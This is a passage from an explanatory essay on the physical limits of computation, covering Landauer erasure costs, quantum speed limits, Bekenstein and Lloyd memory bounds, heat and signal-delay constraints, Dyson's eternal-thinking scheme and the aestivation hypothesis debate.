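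The computer must contain this energy but need not use it up. The same energy could in principle keep driving reversible steps, whereas erasure dissipates energy as heat.

Flipping a bit with only kT ln 2 of energy at 300 kelvin takes at least 58 femtoseconds, and one cycle of a five-gigahertz processor is about 3,500 times as long. This minimum time would therefore limit computation before energy use does only in a very cold reversible machine that drives each step with very little energy. At a billionth of a kelvin, the minimum is 17 milliseconds per flip.

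*Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a system can't reach this limit exactly if noise gives every one of its possible states some probability, as thermal noise does. It may also be possible to avoid the limit. In 2017, Stephen Jordan described theoretical quantum computers whose speed, relative to their energy, grows without bound as the computation gets longer. He argued that a true speed limit also requires limits on how densely a machine can store information and how fast it can send it.

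### How much fits in a kilogram

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived the most general limit on memory from the physics of black holes. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, with all its mass counted as energy, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Only a black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound. Counting the states available to matter and radiation in a given volume gives a tighter limit. Lloyd estimates 2.1 × 10³¹ bits for the same kilogram and litre, but only if all the matter has turned into radiation. Ordinary solid matter contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei per kilogram, and experimenters have already stored single bits on single nuclei, so 10²⁵ bits is a more realistic target.

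Memory can easily run out before energy does. A map of the Earth's surface with one bit per square millimetre takes 5 × 10²⁰ bits. Erasing it once at the Landauer bound takes about 1.5 joules. Storing it would take 50 milligrams of matter at one bit per nucleus, but over 60 million of today's one-terabyte drives. Storage is therefore likely to limit an agent that keeps a detailed model of things that rarely change, since such a model needs little or no power to maintain. It also limits a reversible computer that has to keep records of its own steps.

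### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combined the limits on speed and memory to calculate the most that a kilogram of matter in a litre of space could compute. His "ultimate laptop" would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. That speed is exactly four times Bremermann's figure, but it is possible only if every operation reaches the faster, two-state rate. Long computations would run at half that speed.

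These numbers are an upper bound and can't serve as a design. To reach them, the computer would have to convert all its mass into energy and control that energy perfectly. Its memory would be radiation at 590 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. No known material could contain that radiation or guide it through a calculation.

Like any reversible computer, Lloyd's computer also has to erase the record of each error, and the resulting entropy has to leave through its surface. Lloyd calculated that it could get rid of about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second at that temperature, so it could tolerate only about one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even then, it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, so it would go through energy equal to its own mass in less than a nanosecond.

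*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* uses gravity to derive speed limits a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel computers and a billion times lower for serial ones.

Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each nucleus and computes through the natural interactions between nuclei and electrons. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. The 100-megawatt data centre in NVIDIA's specifications performs 1.4 × 10²¹, so even this looser limit is out of reach for now. Moving data in and out would probably become a bottleneck much sooner. Reading 10²³ bits in sequence, at a trillion bits per second, would take over 3,000 years.

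### Surfaces and distances

The heat a computer produces grows with its volume if its parts stay the same, but the heat it can lose grows only with its surface area. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates at most 459 watts per square metre. A one-litre cube in cold space therefore loses about 28 watts, enough for about 10²² erasures per second at the Landauer bound. If the cube stored one bit in each cubic nanometre, it could erase each bit only about once every 100 seconds, even with unlimited power. For a cube ten times as wide, the interval would be about 1,000 seconds.

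Flowing air or water removes heat much faster than radiation does, but it only moves the heat elsewhere, and a planet as a whole can lose heat only by radiation. If an agent with plentiful nuclear fuel released as much heat on Earth as the planet absorbs from sunlight, Earth's effective radiating temperature would rise by 19 per cent, from about 255 to 303 kelvin. Heat removal would therefore limit computation on a planet long before such an agent ran out of fuel.

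A computer with a hotter surface can erase more bits per second. The power the surface radiates grows with its temperature as T⁴, while the minimum heat per erased bit grows only as T, so the maximum erasure rate grows as T³. Lloyd's computer relies on this, but ordinary hardware would melt at such high temperatures.

The machine could also spread out to get more surface, but its signals would then have further to travel. Light covers only six centimetres in one cycle of a five-gigahertz processor. It takes 42 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter, so an agent the size of the Earth would need at least 85 milliseconds to send a signal to its far side and get an answer. If a robot's prediction errors double ten times a second, they would nearly double in that time.

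The parts of a large agent can still work at the same time, examining separate branches of a plan or watching different places, and each can react quickly to what happens nearby. The agent is slow only when a decision depends on information from all over the machine, or when each step of a calculation needs a result from far away. So when an agent has to respond quickly as a single unit, signal delay limits it before energy does.

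Packing a computer's parts more tightly shortens the signal delay between them but leaves less room for memory. In Lloyd's one-litre computer, each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the computer. The extreme case is a one-kilogram black hole, where a signal would travel around it in about the time a bit takes to flip. It could hold only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about 5,000 terabytes, and would evaporate after roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Nobody knows whether a black hole could compute, because the answer depends on an unfinished theory of quantum gravity.

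### What the Sun could pay for

About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. At the Landauer bound for 300 kelvin, this would pay for

1.7 × 10¹⁷ / (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6 × 10³⁷

erasures per second. If each signal at a synapse made the brain erase ten bits, this would be enough for about 6 × 10²² human brains. The whole output of the Sun, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, would pay for 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second.

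Such budgets would support huge world models or a great many agents, but not much deeper planning. A planner that checks every sequence of choices, with 35 options at each step, could look only about six steps further ahead with the Sun's whole output than with the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

An agent that used the Sun's whole output at 300 kelvin would also have to radiate the heat away, which would require a sphere at least 2.6 × 10¹¹ metres in radius, 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Light takes 29 minutes to cross a sphere of that size. The agent could sustain 10⁴⁷ erasures per second, but a decision that drew on its whole memory would take at least about half an hour.

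### Thinking for ever on finite energy

A star eventually burns out, so an agent's total energy supply might limit its thinking even if its power did not. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could think forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He assumed that thought depends on the thinker's structure and not on its material, and that the speed of thought is proportional to the thinker's temperature, T. If each thought produces a fixed amount of entropy, it takes energy proportional to T, so the thinker needs power proportional to T².

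An agent uses less energy at lower temperatures, but it also has a harder time getting rid of heat. Dyson showed that for an agent with a fixed number of electrons, the maximum rate of radiating heat falls as the cube of temperature, while the rate of producing heat falls only as the square. Below a certain temperature, the agent would produce heat faster than it could radiate it, and so would overheat.

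He proposed hibernation as a solution. The thinker is awake for only a fraction of the time, proportional to T, but radiates heat all the time. Its average rate of thought is then proportional to T² and its average power to T³. If it lowers its temperature over time as t⁻ᵖ, then

total thought ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt and total energy ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt.

Total thought grows without limit if p is at most 1/2, and total energy use stays finite if p is more than 1/3, so any value between these allows endless thought on a finite supply of energy. Dyson chose 3/8. Total thought then grows as the fourth root of time, so a thinker must last 16 times as long to have twice as many thoughts. He calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could survive forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a few hours.

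Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that Dyson's scheme can't work. By then astronomers had found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the acceleration continues, space will always contain faint radiation at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and a thinker can't stay colder than that without a refrigerator. Each erasure will always take at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of erasures. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) also concludes that the scheme fails if the acceleration continues.

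Krauss and Starkman thought the hibernation scheme would fail even in a universe without acceleration. A hibernating thinker needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. Reversible computing doesn't help enough, because a thinker with finite memory that keeps learning must eventually erase some of its data. If it never erases anything, it can only rearrange the data it already has. A closed machine with n bits has 2ⁿ states, so it must eventually repeat itself, although with 10²⁵ bits this would take an unimaginably long time.

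Dyson later conceded in Edge's *Is Life Analog or Digital?* that Krauss and Starkman are right if life is digital, but wrote that life may survive for ever if it is analog. The number of available atoms limits the size of a digital memory, but an analog memory might store information in a quantity such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, an observer could in principle measure that angle to more and more digits. But analog storage doesn't remove the minimum temperature, which seems to me the stronger objection, so it helps only if the expansion stops accelerating.

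Krauss and Starkman estimate that these limits would matter at times of 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years. Total energy would limit an agent's thinking before power did only if the agent did not care how long its thinking took.

### Is it worth waiting for a colder universe?

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argued that an agent that can't think for ever, but wants to think as much as possible, should save its energy and wait. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin, and in roughly 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to its minimum of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Because the Landauer bound is proportional to temperature, a joule will then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. Sandberg and colleagues suggested that we might see no alien civilisations because they have gathered their resources and are now sleeping.

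Sandberg and colleagues' own calculations show that other limits would take away much of the gain. A computer at the minimum temperature with a radius of 50 megaparsecs, the size of a galaxy supercluster, would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat of one erasure. Signals would take 326 million years to cross it. By the Margolus-Levitin limit, a bit with an energy of only kT would take about 140 billion years to flip (they give 380 billion), although a bit with more energy could flip faster.

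A more realistic estimate assumes a temperature of 10⁻⁸ kelvin, because below that quantum effects, rather than heat, limit how reliably the machine can store bits. At that temperature, each unit of energy allows about 300 million times as many erasures as at today's background temperature, rather than 10³⁰ times as many. The machine would run on about ten billion watts, as much as a very large power station, and could make about 10⁹³ erasures before its energy ran out.

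Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, objected to the whole idea of waiting. They pointed out that a computer doesn't have to release its entropy into the background radiation. It can put it into anything nearby that is not yet in equilibrium. For example, an engine running between a hot rock and a cold one can power an eraser, which moves entropy from the memory into the cold rock. This can go on until the rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

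(S_max − S)/(k ln 2),

where S is the rocks' entropy at the start and S_max is the most entropy they could have with the same energy. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in this formula, so waiting for it to fall gains nothing.

The sky matters only once the rocks have reached the same temperature. Suppose they are then at temperature T_R, the sky is at T, and C is their heat capacity. An ideal engine running between the rocks and the sky can pay for

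N = (C/k ln 2)(T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

erasures. For rocks at 300 kelvin, waiting for the sky to cool from 3 kelvin to 0.3 kelvin makes N about 10.5 times as large. An agent that used up the difference at 3 kelvin, and then used each small further drop as it came, would gain almost nothing from the later cooling. At this stage it does pay to wait.

Bennett and colleagues suggest that even then, the agent could shut some of today's background radiation inside an insulated box and use that as the cold rock. It would have a reason to wait only after it had taken control of all the matter within its reach and used up every temperature difference there.

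The reply seems right to me, and it doesn't deny that a joule could eventually power far more erasures in a colder universe. An agent that puts its entropy into a store it controls uses up only one bit of that future capacity for each bit it erases now. It would use up far more by letting heat escape into today's relatively warm sky. This favours careful reversible engineering over sleep, although both papers assume engines and insulation far better than anyone can build. Bennett and colleagues also caution that their model leaves out features of the real background radiation, such as its falling density, which might undermine both arguments.

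They add that friction and errors together determine the most energy-efficient speed, much as resistance and leakage do for an adiabatic circuit. If errors occur at a constant rate over time, a slower computer has more of them to erase per step. An agent with limited energy would therefore get less thinking done if it slowed down too far, even if it had unlimited time.
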